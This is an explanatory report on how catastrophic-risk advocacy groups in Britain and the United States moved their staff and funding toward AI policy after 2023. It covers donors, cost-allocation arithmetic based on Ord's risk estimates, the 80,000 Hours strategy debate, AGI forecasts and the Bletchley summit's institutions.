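# How general catastrophic-risk advocates moved toward AI policy after 2023

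## What general catastrophic-risk advocates did before 2023

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI). General catastrophic-risk advocates are organizations that press or advise governments on such risks as a class, whereas most campaigners focus on a single hazard. Before 2023 they were few and mostly small, and the best known worked in Britain and the United States. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and a year later the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Much of the advocates' staff time and money then went to AI policy, the work on laws, standards, institutions and international agreements that govern AI. But AI was already a larger part of their work than one might expect of organizations with a general focus.

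### Why anyone treats these risks as one class

Scholars have not agreed on how bad a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. According to *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, by Jehn, Engler and colleagues, the term usually means the death of a significant fraction of humanity or a significant loss of well-being across the globe. The paper traces the prominence of the term "global catastrophic risk" to a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. "Existential risk", a term Bostrom introduced in 2002, is narrower. It covers human extinction and outcomes about as bad, such as a collapse from which nobody recovers. Some writers set numerical thresholds. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a House of Lords committee from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues mention two, the loss of 10% of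 the human population (nearly 800 million people) and a death toll above 10 million. British advocates mostly avoided the problem by using the term "extreme risks", which covers both global catastrophic and existential risks.

The causes have little in common. Expertise in viruses doesn't carry over to missiles, and neither kind helps much with machine learning. The case for grouping them is that governments neglect them for the same reasons and that some remedies would help with all of them.

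Governments neglect these disasters partly because each is unlikely in any one year, so a minister can expect to leave office before it comes. Preparation costs money now, while the benefit goes largely to other countries and later generations. Often no single department is responsible for the problem. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that features most in this report, blames a habit of putting the urgent before the important, which its *About* page describes as "a permanent feature of modern government".

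This diagnosis has outside support. In a January 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023), a member of the Lords committee on risk recalled joining it in the hope of examining dangers from new technologies such as AI. The committee instead found that British officials rarely planned more than two years ahead and were biased against unlikely, high-impact risks. Covid-19 was a harsher example. *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) notes that the latest National Risk Register had put the possible toll of a new infectious disease other than influenza at up to 100 deaths.

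The shared remedies are called all-hazards resilience, meaning preparation that helps whatever the cause of a disaster, such as national risk assessment, stockpiles and backup food supply. A large volcanic eruption and the smoke from a nuclear war would both dim the sun and ruin harvests, so one plan for feeding people without normal farming would work for both. Avin and colleagues argued for investing in systems that several risks threaten, including power, food and the channels a society uses to share information and make decisions. The US Congress adopted the assessment part of this idea in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act.

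All-hazards measures help people survive a disaster and recover from it, but they do much less to prevent one. A grain reserve will not stop a terrorist from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus, and it is of little use against an AI system that has escaped human control. Prevention requires measures designed for a specific hazard, so advocates who work on it have to choose among hazards.

General catastrophic-risk advocates chose which hazards to work on by comparing them, whereas arms-control and health-security bodies usually start with one kind of hazard. An arms-control group works on a weapon and the treaties about it, hires people who understand warheads and verification, and deals mainly with foreign and defence ministries. A health-security institute similarly focuses on pathogens and works with laboratories and health departments. General advocates aimed at the centre of government,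 including the cabinet office, the treasury and whoever wrote the national risk assessment. Ord and colleagues, for example, left nuclear war and climate change out of their main recommendations because both already received far more attention from policymakers. If the comparison between hazards changed, a general advocate could turn to AI without changing its mission, which an arms-control group could not do.

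### How an advocate works

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, which Cambridge students set up in 2017, is the best-documented case. All-party groups are informal clubs of members of the British Parliament with no powers or public budget, so outside donors often pay for their staff. *APPG for Future Generations Impact Report 2020 − 2021* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) covers thirteen months of the group's work, which cost £63,500 and employed the equivalent of 1.7 people. Brian and Hilton roughly estimated that staff spent 35% of their time on campaigns, 25% on research, 20% on running events and recruiting members, and the rest on administration and networking.

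Much of this was practical help for politicians. The staff held thirteen events. They wrote speaking notes, a newspaper article and briefings for a debate on global security that the Liberal Democrat member Wera Hobhouse had secured. They helped a Scottish member, Philippa Whitford, draft a party resolution, and they helped redesign a bill on the well-being of future generations to appeal to Conservatives. They also wrote a paper on the lessons of Covid-19 for risk management and presented it to more than thirty parliamentarians and to senior civil servants.

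Brian and Hilton denied that the group was a lobby and described its work as non-partisan support. But the work was close to lobbying, since they measured success by policy changes and the campaign for that one bill took a quarter of staff time. American groups have a further reason to be careful with the word "lobby", because tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience worked more closely with officials. Its methods included workshops, advice on policy decisions, "red-teaming" (looking for weak points in a plan) and placing experts inside government, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* entry. The Centre also answered official requests for comment. Between late September 2022 and mid-February 2023 it posted five responses and submissions. Two were about AI, one was about pandemics, and the other two dealt with national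 resilience and the government's general security strategy.

It is hard to establish whether any of this changed policy, because several bodies usually push for the same thing. Sam Hilton, who ran the parliamentary group's staff until early 2021, reviewed its results under his forum name, weeatquince (2025), in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*. He gave the group half of the outside credit for two results: the creation of a Lords committee on risk, and a government promise to review how it assessed risks. Officials later lengthened the horizon for some risks from two years to five. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* profile, written to advise donors, lists this change among the policies the Centre contributed to. Both accounts may be right, but both come from people with a stake in the answer. Hilton called the improvements incremental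 and thought in hindsight that more specific work on specific risks could have achieved more.

### Who paid

Advocates had little funding. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated that the whole world spent about $100 million a year on reducing existential risk, and only part of that reached advocates. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used his figure in 2021 to argue for more public research money. By June 2022 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly gives away the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The EA Forum's entry on the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also mentions more than £1 million from a private foundation and two gifts of $100,000. According to the forum's entry on the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given that group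 over $250,000, and a pool called Effective Altruism Funds had added some $60,000. The largest funder in the wider field was Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Most of these donors shared the outlook of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find where a given amount of money or work does the most good. They commonly rank problems by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few others are working on them) and tractability (how much extra effort would achieve). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience lists this way of choosing problems as one of its inspirations, along with social justice and private-sector risk management.

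Longtermism is the view that people in the distant future matter as much as people alive today, and that improving their prospects is a moral priority now. Because extinction would mean that those future people never live, longtermists put far more weight on preventing it than the immediate deaths alone would justify. They care more about a hazard that could kill everyone than about one that could kill a tenth of humanity.

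Together these views made donors generous toward causes that ordinary philanthropy ignored, but they also made the support conditional. Donors funded pandemic preparedness because of how they ranked it against other causes, so a donor who revised the ranking had a reason to move the money. Grantees had few other donors to turn to, and one of the richest stopped giving when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

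### The usual portfolio, 2020 to 2022

*Future Proof*, a report by eleven authors that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in June 2021, is the clearest statement of what a general advocate wanted. It argued that Britain should not prepare only for another Covid-19, because nobody knew which disaster would come next. It made nineteen recommendations in four areas. The amounts below are totals of the yearly costs it gave for those recommendations.

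| Area | Recommendations | Costed requests per year | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 4 | £2.0 million | Screen all DNA synthesis for dangerous pathogens |
| Artificial intelligence | 5 | £2.3 million | Keep AI out of nuclear command and control |
| Risk management | 6 | £14.1 million | Appoint a Chief Risk Officer for the whole government |
| Research | 4 | £35.0 million | Give free computing power to AI safety and other beneficial projects |

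AI is one chapter among several in the report, and the longest list of recommendations is about risk management in general. The report called for small units in the departments below the chief risk officer and an independent institute to audit the whole system. But AI accounts for about 70% of the proposed yearly spending if the AI chapter is combined with the £35 million under research, all of which is for computing power. That figure should not carry much weight, because nine of the nineteen recommendations had no price and the computing power was also meant for work such as medical research.

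A Spanish-language project covered a wider range of risks. *Improving the public management of global catastrophic risks* describes how García, Sevilla and Aristizábal began it during the pandemic, partly because hardly anyone did such work outside Britain and the United States. They wanted plans for food-chain disruption, nuclear war, extreme climate change, AI and pandemics. They started by interviewing the directors of six organizations in Spain's civil protection system about how officials there identify and rank risks, which led to a cooperation agreement with Madrid's city hall. The project grew into an organization, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which sought $733,000 for 2023. One of its three planned areas of work was AI, with Spain as a testing ground for European AI regulation. The other two were food supplies for a nuclear winter in tropical Latin America and biosecurity networks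 across the region.

Both organisations do broad-portfolio advocacy, which here means policy work with dedicated staff or money for at least two hazards besides AI, or for measures that apply to all hazards. The Spanish-language group meets the first condition. The British centre works on only one hazard besides AI, biosecurity, but meets the second condition through its work on risk management.

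At least one general advocate, an American think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), had turned most of its research toward AI a year before ChatGPT existed. GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists nine new publications, all about AI. The institute attributed this focus to funding from one donor, Gordon Irlam, and funding would also be a reason for later shifts toward AI. Its outreach to government that year also centred on AI, through a risk framework that the US standards agency was drafting.

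### Share, amount and work

Three measures help describe what happened next: the share of money that goes to each risk, the absolute amount, and what the staff work on. These can move in different directions. For example, if an organization's budget grows from £1 million to £3 million over a few years, the share spent on one risk can fall while the amount rises.

| Work | First budget | Share | Second budget | Share |
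|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | £400,000 | 40% | £600,000 | 20% |
| All-hazards resilience | £300,000 | 30% | £300,000 | 10% |
| AI policy | £300,000 | 30% | £2,100,000 | 70% |

Biosecurity's share of the budget has halved, yet it has £200,000 more to spend. Resilience has fallen from 30% to 10% of the budget, but its funding is unchanged before inflation. This is reweighting, a change in the shares that go to different risks, whether or not work on any of them falls in absolute terms. Displacement is an absolute fall in work on one risk because money or staff went to another. It would have occurred if the budget had stayed at £1 million and the director had dismissed the biosecurity team to pay for more AI work. A cut is not displacement if it has another cause, such as a biosecurity donor going bankrupt.

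Budgets cannot fully show how advocates' work changed, because someone has to decide which category each project belongs in. Ord and colleagues listed the proposal to keep AI out of nuclear command under AI, but a nuclear policy group could as easily have called it nuclear work. If a funder moved such a project from nuclear policy to AI, its accounts would show less spending on nuclear policy and more on AI, even though the work itself had not changed.

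## The argument for moving effort to AI, and the objections

The argument for moving effort to AI has four premises: AI is the largest catastrophic risk, it may become dangerous soon, few people work on reducing the danger, and those people have the most influence now, before governments and companies settle the rules. If all four are true, an organization that wants to prevent as much harm as it can should spend its next hour or pound on AI, however much it also worries about pandemics and nuclear war.

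The fullest public version of this argument is 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (March 2025). 80,000 Hours is a British non-profit in the effective altruism movement that gives career advice and steers people towards jobs in catastrophic-risk work. It is not a policy advocate. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so it already accepted the first premise, but its staff had changed their estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, said they used this term for a system that does as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

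When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the statement on the EA Forum, it called AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It cited as evidence the forecasting website Metaculus, research on the limits to scaling up AI, and the views of people inside AI companies. It thought that little work had gone into reducing the risks and that there was still a chance to have influence before laws and norms became fixed. It also admitted that it was making a bet that might fail.

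### What 80,000 Hours would stop doing

80,000 Hours would keep its existing articles on other problems online but might promote them less. It would do little or no research into non-AI careers and expected to publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI. It suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

The podcast would shift to AI less completely. Luisa Rodriguez, who works on it, wrote in the forum discussion that 80,000 Hours (2025) expected about 80% of episodes over the next two years to be about AI. In 2024, around 12 of 38 had been. At the same output, episodes on other subjects would fall from 26 a year to about eight, and keeping them at 26 would have required releasing 130 episodes a year. The plan therefore meant replacing other episodes with ones on AI, although many of those lost would have been about subjects such as global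 health and animal welfare rather than other catastrophic risks.

Conor Barnes, who works on the job board, said that biosecurity and nuclear security still counted as relevant to a world with AGI, and that the higher bar would mostly affect jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate. Careers advisers would still talk to people interested in any of the top problems, but with a higher bar for those whose main interest was not AI.

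### Dividing money by risk

The best-known estimates behind the first premise come from Toby Ord's 2020 book, *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

Suppose that returns diminish logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of the money spent on a risk reduces it by the same amount. Let *r* be the size of a risk, *t* its tractability and *x* total spending on it. The benefit is then *t* × *r* × ln(*x*), and one more pound adds *t* × *r* / *x*. Donors can do better by moving money whenever a pound adds more in one place than in another, so the best division makes *t* × *r* / *x* equal for every risk. Spending on each risk should therefore be proportional to *t* × *r*. If all three risks are equally tractable, spending should be proportional to *r* alone. The three estimates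 add up to about 0.134, so AI, at 0.1, would get 74% of the money.

| Assumption | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimates, equal tractability | 74% | 25% | 1% |
| Nuclear war raised to 1 in 100 | 70% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear war raised to 1 in 30 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| AI half as tractable as the others | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Next ten years only, 50% chance of AGI | 94% | 6% | 0.2% |
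| Next ten years only, 2% chance of AGI | 37% | 61% | 2% |

The last two rows cover only the next ten years and are based on two further assumptions, that AGI carries a 1 in 10 risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives and that the other two risks are spread evenly over a century. A 50% chance of AGI within ten years then means a 1 in 20 chance of catastrophe from AI, compared with 1 in 300 from pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from nuclear war.

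The nuclear estimate matters least to AI's share. Increasing it tenfold lowers that share by only four or five percentage points, though it multiplies the nuclear budget by more than nine. Tractability matters more, since AI and pandemics would deserve equal money if the same effort achieved only a third as much on AI as on pandemics. The expected date of AGI matters most, which helps explain why a change in forecasts could lead an organization that had ranked AI first for nine years to move more effort to it.

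All the inputs are judgments. Nobody can estimate the frequency of AI catastrophes by counting past ones, and tractability is even harder to estimate because nobody knows how much risk a new law or treaty would remove. It is also an assumption that returns diminish logarithmically. If they did not diminish at all, all the effort should go to AI.

Ord's estimates also cover only existential catastrophe, which favours AI. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would not count. zdgroff, who worked full-time on AI, commented on the 80,000 Hours post that putting existential risk above every other cause probably requires longtermism, and that a movement unsure about longtermism should give some weight to causes that don't depend on it. Arden Koehler, who ran the 80,000 Hours website, answered that the risks from AGI were high enough to come first even without extreme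 views about the far future, though one might need to care somewhat about people not yet born. For a government, which answers to living voters, a billion deaths are reason enough to prepare. An advocate who takes that view should start from different estimates, and nuclear war would probably get more than 1%.

The calculation also applies to a whole field, not to each organization in it. A small organization's budget barely affects the returns to work on any risk, so it does best by spending everything on the risk where the next pound does the most good. A field could reach the 74% split with every member working on a single risk, as long as they did not all choose the same one. 80,000 Hours believed that most of the best careers now involved AI, but did not think everyone should work on it.

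### Money, neglect and shared mistakes

As money came in, AI became less neglected, which under the logarithmic rule lowers the value of each further pound. Suppose that donors together spend £90 million on AI, £9 million on pandemics and £1 million on nuclear war. On Ord's estimates, with equal tractability, the next pound would do more than three times as much good on pandemics as on AI. AI would still be the largest risk, but it would already be getting more than its share of the money.

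Supporters of the move can reply that AI will become even less neglected. Ord's *Broad timelines* (2026), an essay on planning under uncertainty, says that AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work on them is worth more today. That is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that AI is still underfunded compared with biosecurity. That comparison depends partly on whose money is counted. AI looks neglected if government budgets are included, because governments have long paid for disease control and nuclear security. It may not be neglected among the few philanthropists who fund catastrophic-risk advocacy.

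These philanthropists mostly share an outlook, so their errors are also correlated. If they are all wrong about when AGI will arrive, their grantees will probably be wrong too, and ten organizations offer little more protection against that mistake than one. In a related argument for diversity, zdgroff said that central organizations should not commit to one cause because nobody can be sure which is most important. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, forum user BiologyTranslated, a prospective biosecurity specialist, noted that the training organization BlueDot had also moved from biosecurity towards AI. BiologyTranslated found a run of sudden changes at several organizations more worrying than any single change.

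Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours, defended the decision on different grounds. She wanted organizations to act on what they believed, and feared they might otherwise miss the most important thing happening in the world. She accepted that the change might be a mistake, either because AI was less dangerous than the staff thought or because the change damaged the wider community. Other organizations could also cover what 80,000 Hours dropped. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement as a whole, said it would keep promoting general principles over any one cause.

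This division of labour works only if another organization offers careers advice across all causes. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in the 80,000 Hours discussion that he wanted such advice to exist but that his organization was not the right one to provide it at the time. He hoped that Probably Good, a smaller careers service, would do more. Other advisers existed, but none had 80,000 Hours' audience, and anyone building a replacement would have to persuade many of the same donors.

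### Lost expertise and lost credibility

Rocky, another commenter on the 80,000 Hours post, argued that AI coming within five years would make experienced people in nuclear security and biosecurity more necessary, whether or not those people believed the forecast. A field that stops recruiting may look healthy for several years because the people already in it keep working. The shortage appears later, and new money cannot quickly produce someone with ten years' experience in arms control or outbreak response.

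Cody Fenwick, of 80,000 Hours, mostly agreed that this work remained important. He replied that the staff had updated their nuclear and biosecurity pages the previous year and that readers who doubted the AI forecasts could still use them. Keeping those pages available does not ensure that new recruits will keep arriving. BiologyTranslated had been heading into clinical medicine but switched to biosecurity after finding the 80,000 Hours list of problems and talking to its careers advisers, and doubted that a newcomer in 2025 would have the same opportunity. An organizer of the University of Chicago's effective altruism group expected to stop sending beginners to 80,000 Hours for advice.

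Credibility is also hard to recover. A group known for warning about AI will struggle to be heard if the predicted changes don't happen, whereas a general advocate could still point to its record on pandemics or risk registers. Ord expects some of this trouble in 2027, because many people heard of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, and took its title as a firm prediction, though it was meant as an illustration. He remarks that academics give a year as the midpoint of a range, while most listeners treat it as a deadline after which they can complain that the prediction failed.

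Koehler conceded the risk to reputation. She wrote that slow AI progress would probably be bad for 80,000 Hours' influence but good for the world, and that she would still be glad to have expressed the staff's views honestly. Another participant asked why people discussed only the downside of being wrong, when an organization that identified the biggest problem early would gain credibility. This is fair, but being right about AI would help advocates mainly on AI policy, while being wrong could hurt all their warnings about unlikely disasters, including accurate ones.

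### When AI makes other disasters likelier

AI could also help someone design a pathogen or hasten a nuclear crisis, which makes the first premise an argument for work on other hazards. If AI doubled Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics from 1 in 30 to 1 in 15, their share of the money in the worked example would rise from 25% to 40%, even if the direct risk from AI stayed the same.

80,000 Hours said it would ask how much a project helped AI go better, not how closely it was related to AI. It kept biosecurity within scope where AI increases the danger. This is AI-intersection work, meaning biosecurity, nuclear or resilience work that funders or advocates present as a response to AI's effect on a hazard. Some projects, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, fit this description easily. All-hazards resilience fits less well because most of its value has nothing to do with AI, so its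 supporters would have to describe only the part that does.

The case for spending on resilience depends on which AI disaster one expects. Resilience is useful if AI leads to a pandemic, a war or a power grid failure that most people survive. It helps little against a loss of control over AI, so people who mainly fear that outcome can accept that AI worsens other risks and still prefer to spend on controlling AI itself.

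### A proposal to commit in advance

On 30 March 2025 a commenter called untanglerfish suggested that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to returning to its broader work if annual AI investment fell below a stated sum, or if AI models had not passed a stated benchmark by 2030. The commenter wanted to reassure people in other fields that an emergency measure would not become permanent.

In the statement, the staff had already described a vaguer plan to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and to revisit their priorities after 2025, but they also said that they would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. Another commenter had asked a few days earlier whether they would publish those signs. Bowerman returned to the discussion on 4 April with detailed plans for the website, podcast, advising and job board. Neither those plans nor the revised statement that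 80,000 Hours issued the following year included conditions for reversing the strategy.

80,000 Hours' statement referred to AGI by 2030 until January 2026, when the organization changed the wording to "within the next decade" but kept the same strategy. It explained in a note that it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a probability above one half.

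This was consistent with the argument. In the worked example, AI work still gets more than half the money until the chance of AGI within ten years falls to about 3.4%, so a delay of a few years changes little. But a date alone is a poor trigger. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is five times too high, the case for concentrating on AI is much weaker even if AGI is close, and no investment figure or benchmark would reveal the error. A useful commitment would also need to cover the size of the risk and whether the work was reducing it.

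### How the forecasts moved

In the forum discussion, Fenwick recalled that in March 2022 forecasters on Metaculus had expected AGI around 2056 to 2058, and that by March 2025 they expected it in 2030. David Mathers, a commenter, objected to using this as evidence. To count as AGI on Metaculus, a system had to pass some tests of coding and general knowledge, assemble a complicated model car and imitate a person in conversation. None of these tasks takes days or weeks, whereas much professional work does. Bowerman agreed that the question was a "mediocre proxy" and said he had included it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

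According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, most of the prominent forecasters it followed then pushed their dates back during 2025, including the Metaculus community and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Only Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, brought his date forward. The Metaculus date was April 2033 in a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026.

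By then forecasts were already starting to move earlier again. Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median forecast for an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved its dates slightly earlier again. Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI later stood at November 2030, close to where it had been when 80,000 Hours announced its change.

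The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather use on its own than the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

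Ord is more cautious, and he forecasts a later milestone. This is AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is already doubling the pace of science and technology. In March 2026 his median for this was 2038, with a 1 in 5 chance that it would come within five years and an 80% range from three years to a century. In July, in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he still thought it was probably a decade away. Part of the gap between his forecast and the AI Futures Project's comes from the difference in milestones, since automating AI research would come before most of its effects on the world.

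The news of 2026 strengthens the premise that AI may become dangerous soon, but it doesn't strengthen the case for every kind of AI work. Passing laws, building institutions and developing the careers of the people who will run them usually take years. In the worked example, a 50% chance of AGI within ten years gave AI 94% of the money. If only a fifth of the AI work took effect before AGI arrived, that share would drop back to 74%. A very early date for AGI therefore favours quick projects over slow ones, and some slow AI projects may do less good than a quick improvement in biosecurity.

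Ord advises planning for the whole range of dates when AI might arrive. He wants governments to prepare much more for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may be focusing too heavily on one. He told Wiblin, the host of the July interview, that he favours a balanced portfolio of projects and rejects blanket advice to work only on those that produce results quickly. A commenter on his essay disagreed and recommended that most people concentrate on early dates, arguing that these are the most dangerous cases and the easiest to plan for. The commenter also expected work aimed at early dates to be more useful if AI came late than work aimed at late dates would be if AI came early.

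Ord tests his view on the decision to write a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. The same discount would apply to a five-year programme to train biosecurity specialists or plan emergency food supplies, provided the work lost all its value once transformative AI arrived. Most such programmes that were worth starting in 2022 would still be worth starting under Ord's estimate of when transformative AI will arrive, but far fewer would be under the estimate Lifland and colleagues gave in November.

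## How ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit created demand for AI policy advice

The case for concentrating on AI persuaded people who already compared risks professionally. Governments gave advocates a more practical reason in 2023, when ministers started asking for help. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, had made AI a common topic of conversation. Ministers had to answer questions about it, but few of their officials knew the subject, which a handful of non-profits had studied for years. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, describes a surge in opportunities for a small number of experts and in demands on them. The field covered by the paper then moved much of its effort from technical research to policy.

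The House of Commons already had an inquiry into AI governance before ChatGPT came out, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience sent it evidence two days before the release. On 22 September 2022, the Centre had published three sets of policy proposals, on AI, biosecurity and risk management. Over the next year, the AI proposals gained by far the most powerful audience.

### From the letters to the taskforce

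In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Elon Musk had helped to fund, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. The same month, the British government published a white paper on AI regulation and invited comments, which let any outside group offer its views. The consultation involved more than 400 stakeholders, according to the biography of Gabi Commatteo, who led it, in Imperial College London's *2026 fellows*.

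The second letter, published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, was a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be made a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, counted more than 350 scientists and industry leaders among the signatories and contrasted their alarm with the government's light-touch policy. General advocates could agree with the whole statement, but it mentioned pandemics and nuclear war only to show how seriously to take AI.

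Non-profits concerned with catastrophic risk wrote both letters, so advocates helped create the demand for policy advice that they later met. They had issued such warnings for years with much less effect, but this time millions of people had used a chatbot, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed the second letter.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in June that Britain would host an AI summit. Policymakers were by then "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, began chairing a new government taskforce on AI the same month. He found that the science and technology department's roughly 1,500 civil servants included one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI systems. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join in April.

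That shortage led to jobs and partnerships within weeks. By 7 September the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had hired researchers who had worked at the Center for AI Safety and at Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. It had also arranged to work with both organizations, the think tank RAND, and ARC Evals, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that designs ways for the public to steer technology, were due to join on secondment. By late October the Taskforce had 11 partner organizations, whose subjects included biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

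The taskforce mainly wanted people who could examine AI models. Experts in national risk registers had little to offer it, and none of the partners it named in September was a general catastrophic-risk advocate. A general advocate that wanted this work would first have had to hire AI specialists.

### Seats at Bletchley Park

Formal preparation for the summit began in early September, when the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also held a roundtable with civil society groups, according to the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In October, Sunak was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023). Places were limited, and Matt Clifford, one of the organizers, expected about 100 people, including ministers and company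 heads, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 46 academic and civil society bodies. They include the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Open Philanthropy. They also include the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which mostly work on harms that AI already causes. Clifford later told a UK parliamentary committee that the agenda had covered discrimination and electoral interference as well as malicious misuse.

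The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) described as a shared understanding of the risks and opportunities of the most advanced AI. Anything advocates said in the sessions therefore came too late to change its text. The summit's follow-up work gave them more useful openings. Governments commissioned Bengio to lead a report on the state of the science, with an expert advisory panel, and agreed to meet again in South Korea and France. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, which would need staff for years.

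### Advisers, recruits and claims of influence

Official lists and job announcements show who attended the summit or changed employer, but not whose advice ministers took. Most of the evidence for that comes from the advocates.

Shahar Avin, lead author of the Cambridge evidence on extreme risks to the House of Lords committee, made the clearest recorded move from general catastrophic-risk work into government. In May 2024 CSER, the Cambridge centre where he worked, announced that he would join the AI Safety Institute on secondment and help lead a grant programme on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. Martin Soto, a technical adviser at the institute, previously modelled AI risks at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case futures, according to SCAI's *Martin Soto* (2025), a conference biography. Soto and the taskforce's recruits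 from Redwood and the Center for AI Safety were already working on AI before they entered government.

GovAI reported more influence, though this is its own account. Its *Annual Report 2023* describes producing memos for British officials, lending staff to the department and speaking at the summit, and calls GovAI "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute. The staff loans are specific enough to check, unlike the effect of the memos. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, also admitted that concrete policy proposals were in short supply across the field, so governments were consulting experts who had often not yet worked out what to recommend. Training more experts became part of GovAI's work. Its three-month fellowships took 12 people in 2022 and 24 in 2023, with 37 planned for 2024, and some former fellows went to the new institute.

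The Centre for Long-Term Resilience also listed continuing advice to the department on AI regulation and a roundtable with Donelan before the Seoul summit of May 2024, but it did not list attendance at the summit itself.

The AI Safety Institute soon employed more people than the groups that had advised it. It had 23 technical researchers by its third progress report and later passed 100 technical staff. An early job advertisement offered £85,000 to £135,000 for one or two years and allowed applicants to come on loan from another employer. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports funding of £66 million a year, which is not far below Toby Ord's earlier estimate of yearly global spending on existential risk.

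### The fellowship dispute in Washington

American officials had the same shortage, and in October 2023 Politico reported that the donor Open Philanthropy was helping to fill it by funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks (summarized in Lazzaro 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was running an inquiry into AI regulation, and the three senators closest to him on the subject each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

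Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention to distant catastrophes and away from rules that would constrain AI companies now. They also saw a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest.

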